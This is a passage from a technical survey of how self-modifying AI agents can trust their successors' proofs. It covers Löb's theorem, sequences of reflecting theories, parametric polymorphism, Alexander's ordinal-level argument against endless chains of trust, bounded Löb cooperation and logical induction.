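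The paradox also arises without formal proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities to avoid Löb's theorem, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it procrastinates in nearly the same way. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces the problem with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It traces the flaw to an endless series of reasoners that each consider the next one sound.

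This is good evidence that a theory's weakness is sometimes useful. An agent should be able to rely on its successors, but only if that reliance cannot be passed from one successor to the next forever. Fallenstein and Soares returned to the subject in a 2015 report (announced in MIRI's *New report*) on how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions.

### Sound theories that prove each other consistent

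Fallenstein and Christiano found a sequence that avoids both the false belief and the procrastination. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, defines it by weakening what each theory asserts about the next:

D(n) = PA + "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Con(D(n + 1))".

The proof that these theories are consistent is the same as for Herreshoff's except for one step. If ZFC were inconsistent, with k the smallest code of a contradiction, D(k) would be equivalent to PA, D(k − 1) to PA + Con(PA), and so on down to D(0). Unlike Herreshoff's, these theories are also sound. D(n) has only one axiom beyond those of PA, and that axiom is true because D(n + 1) is consistent.

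The theories do not prove that ZFC is inconsistent. In Herreshoff's sequence, D(n) inferred that claim from the fact that D(n + 1) proved it. The claim is Σ1, because it states that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and D(n) can no longer infer Σ1 claims from the fact that D(n + 1) proves them.

D(n) can accept Π1 claims from D(n + 1), since consistency is enough for those. An agent whose goal is "the server never outputs X" can therefore approve a successor, which can approve another, indefinitely. Fallenstein's example is the goal "do not destroy the world", assuming that a computer could check at any given time whether the world still exists. "Someone eventually presses the button" is a Σ1 goal, so the agent does not trust its successor with it and presses the button itself. If the goal has a deadline, such as pressing the button within 1,000 steps, the agent may wait,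 but its proofs are true, so the button does get pressed.

Some goals are Π1 even though they do not look it. Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent that must prove that an action will earn at least as much total reward as its default. Both totals are infinite sums in which later rewards count for less. The comparison is equivalent to saying that, for all t and u,

(reward from the action up to step t) + (the most it could earn after t) ≥ (reward from the default up to step u).

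A computer can check this for each pair of numbers t and u if it can calculate the rewards and their weights exactly. So an agent can use the sequence to pursue the highest total reward and still approve successors.

These theories do become weaker along the sequence, since D(n) proves Con(D(n + 1)) and D(n + 1) cannot. But the loss is small. Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, and conjectures that every theory in the sequence has PA's ordinal, ε0. The conjecture is correct on the standard definition, because adding a true sentence of arithmetic does not change a theory's ordinal. The theories also have the same provably total functions as PA, so none of the agents can approve the Goodstein server.

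The construction relies on the consistency of ZFC. If k were the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the agent at step k would have only PA and could not approve an equally strong successor. Fallenstein notes that we can replace ZFC in the condition with D(0) itself. We then need only believe that PA, PA + Con(PA) and the later theories formed in this way are all consistent.

*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) credits Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with independently proving that sequences of consistent theories with this property exist. Stronger trust is not always possible. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) shows that no program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories containing PA in which each theory proves the next one's uniform reflection principle for Σ2 formulas.

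### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism lets every agent in the line reason in exactly the same theory. The theory, which we can call P, consists of PA and a new symbol κ. This symbol stands for some natural number, but no axiom says which. For every formula φ, P has the axiom

κ > 0 → (Prov(P, φ(κ)) → φ(κ − 1)).

So P accepts its own theorems after reducing κ by 1. As with uniform reflection, φ may also contain other variables, which we need to describe an agent's actions.

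An agent A may take an action only after proving in P that the action keeps the server from outputting X for the next κ steps. Suppose A is deciding whether to build an exact copy of itself, and building the copy takes one step.

1. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ > 0, A first checks that the server does not output X during the building step.
3. The copy will act only after proving in P that its action is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, A can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
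4. The building step and the next κ − 1 steps make κ steps. So A can prove that building the copy is safe for κ steps.

A therefore builds the copy, which can build another copy for the same reason.

The axioms of P are true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they are true because the condition κ > 0 fails. Suppose they are true when κ is 5. Then all theorems of P are true when κ is 5, so if P proves φ(κ), then φ(5) is true. This is what the axioms mean when κ is 6. The same argument leads from any number to the next. P is therefore consistent, and we can conclude from outside P that an action which P proves safe for κ steps is safe forever.

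The agents cannot draw that conclusion in P. If we added κ > 0 as an axiom, P would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. Because κ might be 0, P also proves no sentence of arithmetic that PA does not prove. Anyone who accepts PA can accept P, but using P does not help them approve a server that they could not approve using PA.

The reduction in κ also prevents procrastination. An agent that leaves the button alone needs κ > 0 to conclude from its axiom that a successor will press it. It has no proof that κ > 0, so it presses the button itself.

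These theories can prevent one agent from using another's finished work. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that faces a difficult decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent knows that the copy takes only actions it has proved safe, so it could save a great deal of time by taking the same action. But the agent can conclude from the copy's proof only that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps, and it needs safety for κ steps. In a related problem, an agent writes a theorem in a notebook and later forgets the proof. When it reads the notebook, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem, but not that the theorem is true.

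A commenter on the post argues that agents should not always imitate their copies. If seeing that it would take an action were enough to convince an agent that the action was safe, someone could get the agent to take any action by telling it that it was about to do so. The post now specifies that the copy made its decision independently. This seems right, since at least one agent has then worked out for itself that the action is safe, but agents that use parametric polymorphism cannot imitate even such a copy.

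The agent can keep its program unchanged, which is an advantage over both of the consistent sequences. An agent that reasons in D(n) can approve only agents that reason in later theories, so a strict safety requirement would make it replace itself at every step. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a version called model polymorphism in HOL4, a program that checks formal proofs. Their version builds models of the logic inside the logic itself, so they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

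### Assertible but perhaps not true

Weaver changes what a theory concludes from its own proofs. He adds a predicate, Assertible(A), which means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting A. Its main axioms are:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A → B and A are both assertible, so is B.
- "For all n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when every instance A(n) is assertible.
- All the axioms of the theory are assertible.

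Let W be PA with this predicate. W proves, as a single sentence, that everything provable in W is assertible. The proof shows that the axioms are assertible and that each step of a proof leads from assertible lines to an assertible line. W also proves that its own consistency is assertible. As in Weaver's earlier argument, W proves that, for every g, "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1" is provable in W. It follows in W that each of these claims is assertible, and so is the general claim.

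W does not include the axiom "if A is assertible, then A", because adding it would make W inconsistent. The proof uses the sentence L, defined as "L is not assertible". If L is true, then it is assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts L. So W proves that L is false. With the extra axiom, W would also prove that L is not assertible, since L would be true if it were assertible. But "L is not assertible" is L itself, so W would prove both L and its negation. Weaver also can't assume that every sentence about assertibility is true or false, because W could then prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

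To make up for the missing axiom, Weaver changes the machine's permissions. If the machine may take an action after proving A, it may also take that action after proving "A is assertible". This gives a principled way to handle the earlier examples. A machine that has proved "A, or W proves A" can act, because A is assertible in either case. A machine that has proved "for all n, W proves A(n)" can act as if it had proved "for all n, A(n)". The rule does not let the machine delete "W proves" wherever it appears, because doing so would be unsafe.

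W's theorem that everything it proves is assertible does not by itself give any reason to believe what W proves, because W's axioms remain true if "assertible" applies to every sentence, including 0 = 1. The assurance comes from a theorem about W that Weaver proves from outside W. If the arithmetical theory underlying W is sound, W never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. As with the other constructions, this assurance depends on already believing in soundness.

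The new permissions also do not solve the problem of successors that act independently. If a successor proves that its action will achieve the goal, its parent can prove only that it is assertible that the goal will be achieved. The grandparent can prove only that it is assertible that this is assertible. Each agent therefore has to accept one more layer of assertibility than the agent it builds. In an endless line of successors, the number of layers would have to decrease forever, which is impossible.

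Weaver avoids this by adding symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on. The first agent acts on κ₁ layers, the second on κ₂, and each can approve the next while reasoning in the same theory. The agents can always approve one more successor because the theory does not fix how many layers remain. No natural numbers satisfy all these axioms together, but any finite number of the axioms can be satisfied at once. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, they do not lead to a contradiction. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number, and doubts that the problem has a more standard solution.

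### Arithmetic without multiplication

Dan Willard constructed theories of arithmetic that prove their own consistency. They avoid Gödel's second theorem by not proving that every pair of numbers has a product. Willard replaces addition and multiplication with operations that never make numbers much larger, such as subtraction and division. The theories can still express multiplication, for example by stating that z divided by x is y, but they do not prove that such a z exists for every x and y.

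Löb's conditions C2 and C3 both require longer proofs to exist whenever shorter ones do. Joining two proofs produces a text whose code is roughly the product of the two original codes, so a theory that does not prove that products exist may be unable to prove that the combined proof exists.

Each of Willard's theories includes as an axiom the statement that no proof from its axioms, including this one, ends in 0 = 1. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, as Stiennon's result also shows, but Willard proved that his theories remain consistent. The axiom can cover a restricted kind of proof that uses no lemmas if the theory does not prove that any two numbers have a product. It can cover ordinary proofs only if the theory also does not prove that any two numbers have a sum.

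Willard can add all of PA's Π1 theorems, rewritten with the new operations, to these theories, so they are stronger than they might sound. But an agent reasoning in one of them could not prove that a server that multiplies any two numbers always gives an answer.

The agent's belief in its own consistency would also not be enough for it to approve a copy of itself. Going from Con(S) to the truth of a Π1 claim that S proves requires provable Σ1-completeness, which calls for long proofs that Willard's theories may be unable to prove exist. Willard showed that his theories do not prove the ordinary reflection principle, only an approximation to it. Each theory also has its own consistency statement as an axiom, so its one-line proof of that statement is no evidence that the theory is consistent. The evidence comes from Willard's own consistency proof, which uses stronger mathematics.

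### Logics without introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies Löb's theorem to the logics of knowledge and belief that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents. Many of these logics include positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes φ also believes that it believes φ. This is condition C3 with belief in place of provability.

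Ahrenbach argues that an agent capable of human-like reasoning can understand self-referential sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then φ". With positive introspection and the usual rules, Löb's theorem then applies to belief. In the standard logics, the agent also never believes a contradiction, and it believes this principle too. It therefore believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true", and by Löb's theorem it believes the contradiction. Adding self-referential sentences therefore makes the most common logic of belief and several logics of knowledge inconsistent.

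He proposes two logics without positive introspection, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. In both, knowledge implies truth and beliefs are consistent. In the first, an agent believes φ only if its knowing φ is consistent with everything it believes. In the second, its knowing φ need only be consistent with everything it knows.

Dropping positive introspection is enough to block Löb's theorem for belief, but it does not make the logic of knowledge safe. In both logics, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows every theorem. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that these two principles conflict if the agent can understand the sentence K, "I do not know K". If the agent knew K, K would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know K, which means K is true. This proves K, so the agent knows it, which is a contradiction.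 Ahrenbach checks his logics using models that contain no such sentence, so the check cannot detect the problem.

Even a repaired version would not help the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model. Any agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a theory containing PA satisfies C3, and its designers can remove the condition only by weakening the theory, as Willard does.

### The constructions compared

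The last column refers to the four kinds of trust that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted a self-modifying agent to have.

| Construction | What it trusts | What it gives up | Kinds of trust it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive sequence | the next theory, for every sentence | consistency | none of any use |
| Herreshoff's sequence | the next theory, for every sentence | soundness, since it proves ZF inconsistent | indefinitely tiling trust, but agents may procrastinate |
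| Fallenstein's sound sequence | the next theory, for Π1 sentences | trust in Σ1 and Π2 claims, and a little strength at each step | indefinitely tiling trust, for Π1 goals |
| Parametric polymorphism | the same theory, with κ reduced by 1 | full use of a copy's finished proofs | indefinitely tiling trust, for goals that we can divide into steps |
| Weaver's assertibility | all its own theorems, as assertible | the step from "assertible" to "true" | reflective and naturalistic trust, and quantified belief as a guide to action |
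| Weaver's assertibility with κ₁, κ₂, … | the next agent's judgements, as assertible | an interpretation of the κ's as ordinary numbers | indefinitely tiling trust |
| Willard's arithmetics | their own consistency | proof that products always exist | none |
| Ahrenbach's logics | the consistency of the agent's beliefs | positive introspection | none |

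## When chains of trust must end

Fallenstein's sound theories form an endless chain in which each theory proves the next consistent, but consistency is a weak property. If each agent must prove something strong enough about the next, every chain ends. Samuel Alexander, a mathematician at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, showed this for agents that know their successors are completely truthful.

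### Programs that name ordinals

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) measures an agent by the ordinals it can name. The names, called notations, are computer programs that print programs. A program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation, and no program is a notation unless this rule makes it one. A program that prints itself is therefore not a notation. Each notation names the least ordinal larger than every ordinal its outputs name.

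| Ordinal | Program | What it prints |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | End | nothing |
| 1 | Print('End') | the program for 0 |
| 2 | Print('Print('End')') | the program for 1 |
| ω | start with X = 'End'; then forever print X and wrap it in another Print | the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on |

The program for ω + 1 prints the program for ω and stops. This notation system is a simplified version of Kleene's O. No program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would itself be a notation, so it would have to print itself, which would make its ordinal larger than itself.

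Alexander identifies an agent with the list of facts it would produce if it spent eternity writing down everything it knows. A computer can generate this list, and the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The agent is truthful if everything on the list is true. The agent's level is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal it can name with a program it knows to be a notation. An agent that recognized only the programs for 0, 1 and 2 would have level 3.

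### Why a parent's level is higher than its child's

Suppose a truthful agent X creates a truthful agent Y, and X knows Y's code and knows that Y is truthful. Alexander proved that X then has a higher level than Y.

1. X knows Y's code, so it can write a program P that works out which programs Y would ever claim to be notations, and prints them. X does not have to run P.
2. X knows that Y is truthful, so it knows that everything P prints is a notation.
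3. X knows the rule that a program is a notation if everything it prints is one. It therefore knows that P is a notation.
4. P names the least ordinal larger than all those Y can name, which is Y's level.
5. X can name Y's level, so its own level is higher.

X needs to know nothing about ordinals beyond the rule in step 3. The theorem also covers an agent that rewrites itself, with the old version as the parent and the new one as the child. It still applies if X chooses among several designs at random. To know that the result will be truthful, X must know that each design is truthful, so each design has a lower level than X.

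The levels in an endless line of such creations would descend forever, which is impossible for ordinals. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) compares this limit with the nineteenth-century biological principle that no line of organisms can continue forever with a single parent in every generation.

An agent can still print its own code and start a copy, which can do the same. The copies may all be truthful, but no agent in this chain can know that the next one is, because by the theorem its level would then have to be higher than its copy's, and the two levels are equal. William Reinhardt had already shown in 1985 that an idealized mechanical agent cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness.

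The theorem need not apply to a child with two parents. Suppose X and X′ trust each other, but each writes part of Y's code and keeps that part secret. Both may know that Y is truthful, but neither can write the program P. Y may then be able to name larger ordinals than either parent can. For example, X might know that p is a notation if q is, while X′ knows that q is a notation. Y can combine the two facts to conclude that p is a notation.

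This loophole closes if one agent alone created both X and X′ and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs, because Y's level would then be lower than that agent's. Alexander suggests that people could therefore create only one AI system to limit how far it can reproduce.

### The argument against an intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, machines design more intelligent machines, which design still more intelligent ones, and so on. Alexander argues that a machine would presumably know the code of any machine it designed, and would make sure that the new machine believed no mathematical falsehoods. Each machine would then have a lower level than its designer. He concludes that an explosion is at least not inevitable.

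An agent's level depends on what it would know after an eternity of thinking, not on its speed or practical skill. A child that needs an hour for work that would take its parent a million years can still have a lower level. Alexander acknowledges that a child may work faster than its parent and solve problems better, and he compares a line of such agents to Kirby and Paris's hydra, which seems to grow but eventually dies.

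Alexander replies that naming larger ordinals takes creativity and an ability to recognize and generalize patterns. This is plausible for someone who invents the notations. But an agent can also learn from a teacher it trusts that a program is a notation, as one does with ε0 in Alexander's own example. The agent's level rises just as much as if it had worked out the notation itself.

The assumption that the parent knows the child is truthful is a more serious problem, because without it a parent can easily create a child with a higher level. Suppose X is truthful and knows its own code. It can write a program Q that prints every program X will ever know to be a notation. It can then build a child that knows everything X knows, plus the axiom "Q is a notation". The child is truthful because the axiom is true, and its level is higher than X's because Q names X's level. The child can build its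 own successor in the same way, so the levels can keep rising. X cannot prove that the axiom is true, but an agent that does not require proof can build the child anyway.

Children can also learn after their creation. Alexander points out that a child has made only finitely many observations at any time, and suggests telling the parent about them before comparing the two. But the parent then knows more than it did when it built the child, and its original level may have been lower than the child's level is now.

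Alexander's theorem is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, especially since today's self-improving coding agents don't construct proofs about their next versions. It is much stronger as a result about trust, because it holds no matter how the agents reason, as long as each one knows the next one's code and knows that the next one is truthful.

### Reflection rank

Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh found a similar limit for theories in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*. Their result concerns Π¹₁ sentences, which are claims about every set of numbers. Well-ordering claims are one example. Another is "however the users behave, every session on this server eventually ends". If users can send any number as a message, a set of numbers can code everything they ever send, and the sentence covers all such sets.

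A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all its Π¹₁ theorems are true. ACA0, the theory of sets of numbers that proves the same theorems about numbers as PA, can express this as a single sentence. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no infinite sequence of theories T0, T1, T2, … such that

- each theory contains ACA0 and has axioms that a computer can list;
- T0 is Π¹₁-sound;
- each theory proves that the next one is Π¹₁-sound.

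The later theories are then Π¹₁-sound too, because "T1 is Π¹₁-sound" is itself a Π¹₁ theorem of T0, and the same argument applies to each theory after T1. The result covers every sequence of this kind, including those that no program could list.

The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead of ordinals. Let D be the statement that such a sequence exists.

1. Reason in ACA0 and assume D. If we drop T0 from the sequence, each remaining theory still proves that the next one is Π¹₁-sound. Let F be the statement that some set of numbers codes a sequence like this starting with T1. F is true.
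2. T0 does not refute F. The negation of F says that no set of numbers codes such a sequence. This is a false Π¹₁ sentence, and T0 proves no false Π¹₁ sentences. So T0 + F is consistent.
3. T0 also proves that T1 is Π¹₁-sound. Together with F, this implies D, with T1 as the first theory of the sequence. So T0 + F proves D, and ACA0 + D must be consistent.
4. We have now proved in ACA0 + D that ACA0 + D is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ACA0 + D is inconsistent, so D is false.

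Walsh's *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) gives a proof by descending ordinals for a related class of theories. If T proves that S is Π¹₁-sound, T has a larger proof-theoretic ordinal than S. This is because T can combine all the orderings that S proves well-ordered into one longer ordering, then use S's soundness to prove that this ordering is well-ordered too. Alexander's program P combines the child's notations in a similar way, and "this program is a notation" is also a Π¹₁ claim.

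Since these chains cannot descend forever, every Π¹₁-sound theory containing ACA0 has a reflection rank. A theory's rank is the least ordinal larger than the ranks of all the theories it proves Π¹₁-sound. ACA0 has rank 0 because it cannot prove the Π¹₁-soundness of any theory containing ACA0. Iterating Π¹₁ reflection α times over ACA0 gives a theory with rank α and proof-theoretic ordinal ε_α. Pakhomov and Walsh (2021), in *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations*, also show that over ACA0, "ACA0 is Π¹₁-sound" is equivalent to "ε0 is well-ordered".

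The rank equals the proof-theoretic ordinal for every Π¹₁-sound theory that contains ACA0⁺, which is ACA0 plus an axiom implying that, for every set X, some set records all the arithmetical truths about X. For weaker theories, the two measures can differ greatly. For example, we can cut off an ordering of Bachmann–Howard length at the first code of a contradiction in ACA0, as we did with the restricted orderings that gave ACA0 + ¬Con(PA) an absurdly large ordinal. Adding to ACA0 the axiom that this ordering is well-ordered gives a theory whose proof-theoretic ordinal is at least the Bachmann–Howard ordinal but whose rank is 0. The rank is 0 because ACA0 + ¬Con(ACA0) proves the same axiom but cannot prove the soundness of any theory containing ACA0.

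A verifier that looked only at the ordinal would therefore greatly overestimate what this theory can certify. But the rank, like the ordinal, can miss an increase in consistency strength. If ZFC is consistent, adding Con(ZFC) to ACA0 changes neither. The rank also does not arrange theories in a single chain. Walsh notes that there are infinite collections of theories in which none proves another Π¹₁-sound.

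### Why arithmetic allows endless chains

Step 2 of the proof fails for Fallenstein's sequence. When a program lists the theories, the statement that each one proves something about the next is a Π2 sentence, because it says that for every n there is a proof. A consistent theory can refute a true Π2 sentence, so we cannot conclude that T0 + F is consistent.

The table shows how much each kind of soundness guarantees.

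| What each theory has, and proves about the next | True sentences it cannot refute | Is an endless chain possible? |
|---|---|---|
| consistency | Σ1 | yes |
| Σ1-soundness | Π1 | yes |
| Σ2-soundness | Π2 | not if a program lists the theories |
| Π¹₁-soundness | Σ¹₁ | no |

Σ1-soundness also covers Π2 claims, so it is enough for an agent whose goal is that a server answers every request. Pakhomov and Walsh constructed an endless chain for this case. Theory n consists of elementary arithmetic and an axiom with two parts:

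- some number p codes a proof of a false Σ1 sentence in IΣ2, which is PA with induction only for Σ2 formulas;
- if we start with elementary arithmetic and add Σ1 reflection p − n times, the result is Σ1-sound.

Each theory has one more step of reflection than the next, so it can prove the next one Σ1-sound. The steps never run out, because no actual number p fits the description, and theory n can prove that p is larger than n.

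The axiom is false, since IΣ2 proves no false Σ1 sentences. Yet every Σ1 or Π2 sentence that these theories prove is true. An agent could therefore use these theories to approve successors that keep a server answering requests, which it could not do with Fallenstein's sound sequence. But the agent's proofs could become impractically long. To prove that p is larger than n, the agent has to check every number up to n. If one of those numbers codes an IΣ2 proof that some program halts, the agent may have to run that program until it halts.

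For Σ2-soundness, step 2 works as long as a program lists the theories. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* examines when endless chains are possible among sequences that a formula can define, even if no program can list them. For Π¹₁-soundness, the complexity of the sequence doesn't matter, because F requires only that some set of numbers codes the sequence.

A chain of theories has to end only if the theories can state that an ordering is well-founded and each one certifies the next one's claims of this kind. Alexander says in a footnote that endless chains exist only for languages weaker than the one his agents understand. The language does matter, since PA cannot state Π¹₁ claims, but it is only part of the explanation. Replacing PA with ACA0 in Fallenstein's construction gives an endless chain of true theories that can all state Π¹₁ claims, each proving that the next is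 consistent.

The limit applies only if the theories are also sound. Herreshoff's sequence can be adapted to ACA0 so that each theory proves the next one Π¹₁-sound, but every theory in the adapted sequence falsely proves that ZF is inconsistent. Parametric polymorphism avoids the limit because its theory proves itself sound only by assuming that κ is greater than 0.

Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay discovered a limitation that applies even to an endless chain of consistency proofs. As with the naive sequence, the theories would be inconsistent if elementary arithmetic could prove, in one general statement, that each theory proves the next one consistent.

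### Trusted systems and human-level reasoning

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use Gödel's and Turing's work to derive a different limit. They prove that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. In their terms, a system is accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

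The main example is a program G that depends on the AI system A. G takes as input a program P and a supposed record of A concluding that P always halts. If the record is not genuine, G stops. If it is genuine, G runs P on the same input and returns a different result from P's.

Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that G always halts, because G runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P halts. But A can never conclude that G always halts. If it did, we could give G its own code and the record of A's reasoning, and G would then have to return a different result from the one it returns.

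This argument uses the same kind of self-reference as Gödel's theorem, but it does not depend on ordinals or on chains having to end. The people can prove more than A because they also assume that A is accurate. They have not proved this, and if it is false, G may not always halt.

We could build a new system A′ that knows G halts, but a new version of G would defeat A′. Repeating this gives a rising series of systems, like Turing's progressions, that can continue without end. Panigrahy and Sharan stress that their result concerns the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. Their definition of human-level reasoning is strict, because a system fails it by missing a single problem like G.

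## Trust from bounded checks and probabilities

In Panigrahy and Sharan's argument, people rely on an AI system because they assume it is accurate. A verifier that cannot prove a system sound can, instead of assuming soundness, rule out mistakes in proofs up to a certain length or estimate how likely the system is to be right.

### Contradictions up to a given length

Let Con(S, n) be the statement that no proof in S with at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1. For each n, PA can prove Con(PA, n) by checking every text of up to n symbols, but the length of such a proof grows exponentially with n. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are more texts of length 100 than atoms in the observable universe.

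Pudlák found far shorter proofs with the kind of truth definition that Artemov uses for single derivations. A proof with n symbols contains no formula longer than n symbols, so one truth definition covers every proof of this length. The length of this argument grows at most polynomially with n. According to *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák later improved the bound to linear for certain theories with finitely many axioms and a suitable system of rules.

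*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) credits Friedman with the result that any PA proof of Con(PA, n) has at least about n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε > 0. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that a bound of this kind implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a theory T proved "for all n, Con(T, n)", it could prove any single case by substituting a number for n. This would add only about as many symbols as the number has digits, so for large n the proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows.

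*The Consistency of Arithmetic* imagines a reader who finds claims about all possible proofs meaningless, but wants to know whether it is worth searching for a contradiction in PA. A proof of Con(PA, n), with n near the limit of what anyone could write down, would answer her question if she accepted the principles behind it. But Pudlák's proofs use PA's own induction axioms. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) notes that a weak theory can verify that such proofs exist for every n. They would therefore exist even if PA were inconsistent, so they can reassure only someone who already accepts PA's axioms.

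The known proofs are much longer when the certified theory is stronger than the verifier's. The only known general method for proving Con(T + Con(T), n) in T is the exponential search. At that rate, a certificate with a billion symbols would rule out only contradictions of about five symbols. Pudlák conjectures that no polynomial-length proofs exist in this case, and more generally that for every theory S there is some theory U for which S has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(U, n). If he is right, any certificate the verifier could read would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the certificate.

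T + Con(T) also cannot prove, for any given list of T-proofs, that the list establishes Con(T + Con(T), n) for every n. With Con(T) as an axiom, it proves that T's Π1 theorems are true. If it could prove that the list establishes every instance, it would prove that no n gives a contradiction, and hence its own consistency.

Adding the slow consistency statement to PA gives a theory that proves more than PA. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* shows that PA still has polynomial-length proofs that this theory contains no contradiction of length n. The main step is to prove that F(ε0, n) exists, where F(ε0, ·) outgrows every function PA can prove total. Calculating the value would take unimaginably long, but PA can prove that it exists by a short induction along an ordinal below ε0. This doesn't refute Pudlák's conjecture about T + Con(T), because the slow consistency theory is only equiconsistent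 with PA.

### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

Any real successor can find only proofs up to some length, so a parent may be able to avoid the Löbian obstacle in practice. For any particular claim φ and length k, PA proves "if φ has a PA proof of at most k characters, then φ". The truth definitions that rule out short contradictions also show that any claim with a short proof is true. A parent could use this to approve a successor whose proofs never exceed k characters, but with this method it needs a new, longer proof each time k increases.

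Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves that a single argument for all lengths would bring the obstacle back. Let T be PA or an extension of it that writes numbers in binary and allows abbreviations. Write Prov(T, φ, k) for "φ has a proof in T of at most k characters". Let p(k) be a claim about the number k, and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. If T proves

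for all k: Prov(T, p(k), f(k)) → p(k),

then for some number K it also proves

for all k > K: p(k).

How fast f has to grow depends on how much longer a proof becomes when T describes and checks it. Critch expects this increase to be roughly proportional to the proof's original length for real proof checkers. In that case, f only has to outgrow the number of digits in k.

The argument follows Löb's but tracks proof lengths. It uses a limit g(k) that, like f(k), grows faster than the number of digits in k, but stays far enough below f(k) to leave room for checking.

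1. The diagonal lemma provides a formula ψ for which T proves ψ(k) ↔ (Prov(T, ψ(k), g(k)) → p(k)).
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters. T can check it, so the statement that ψ(k) has such a proof also has a proof, though a longer one.
3. Joining these proofs gives a proof of p(k). For large k, it has fewer than f(k) characters.
4. By assumption, p(k) follows. So T has shown that if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k). By line 1, this is ψ(k) itself.
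5. Steps 2 to 4 form one proof of fixed length that covers all large k. Inserting a particular k adds only about as many characters as k has digits, so for large k the result fits within g(k) characters.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give p(k).

Suppose a successor has memory size k and searches only for proofs of up to f(k) characters. If its parent could prove, with a single argument covering every k, that whatever the successor proves about an action is true, then the parent could already prove that the action achieves the goal for every sufficiently large k. The parent can still approve a successor for one fixed k, but doing so may take too much computation if the successor is meant to find much longer proofs than the parent can.

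Critch also uses the theorem to create trust between programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's code. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two copies of FairBot seem bound to defect, because each must first prove that the other will cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either expected this or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

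For large k, the two copies cooperate. Let p(k) be the claim that they do. If p(k) has a short proof, both copies find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. T can prove this for all k, and the theorem then gives p(k). The result also holds between different programs if each allows for longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer. The method works because finding a proof of cooperation causes the programs to cooperate. It cannot help a parent determine whether its successor's proofs are right, because a proof that a server is safe does not make the server safe.

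### Probabilities as prices

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them each day, while a slow process lists the theorems of some theory. The probabilities serve as prices. Each day, traders can buy or sell shares in a sentence φ at the reasoner's current probability for φ, and a share pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A trader is a strategy computable in time polynomial in the day number. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The paper constructs a logical inductor by combining all the traders into one and setting each day's prices to leave this combined trader almost no expected profit.

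The criterion makes the reasoner learn patterns. If a fast program lists theorems φ1, φ2, φ3 and so on, the reasoner's probability for φn on day n approaches 1, even if the proofs are extremely long. If that probability fell below 95% infinitely often, a trader could buy a share on one of those days, wait until the slow process proved the theorem, take a profit of at least five cents, and repeat. The trader's profits would grow without limit while it never risked more than a dollar at a time.

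### Relying on a stronger theory because of its record

If PA settles a logical inductor's bets, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns to Con(PA, f(n)) on day n approaches 1 as n increases. This holds even when nobody could complete the check by day n. If ZFC is consistent, the same is true of Con(ZFC, f(n)). Each of these statements is true and a computer can check it, so each is a theorem of PA and the argument about traders applies. As one check after another finds no contradiction in ZFC, the inductor comes to assign high probability to the statements whose checks are still running.

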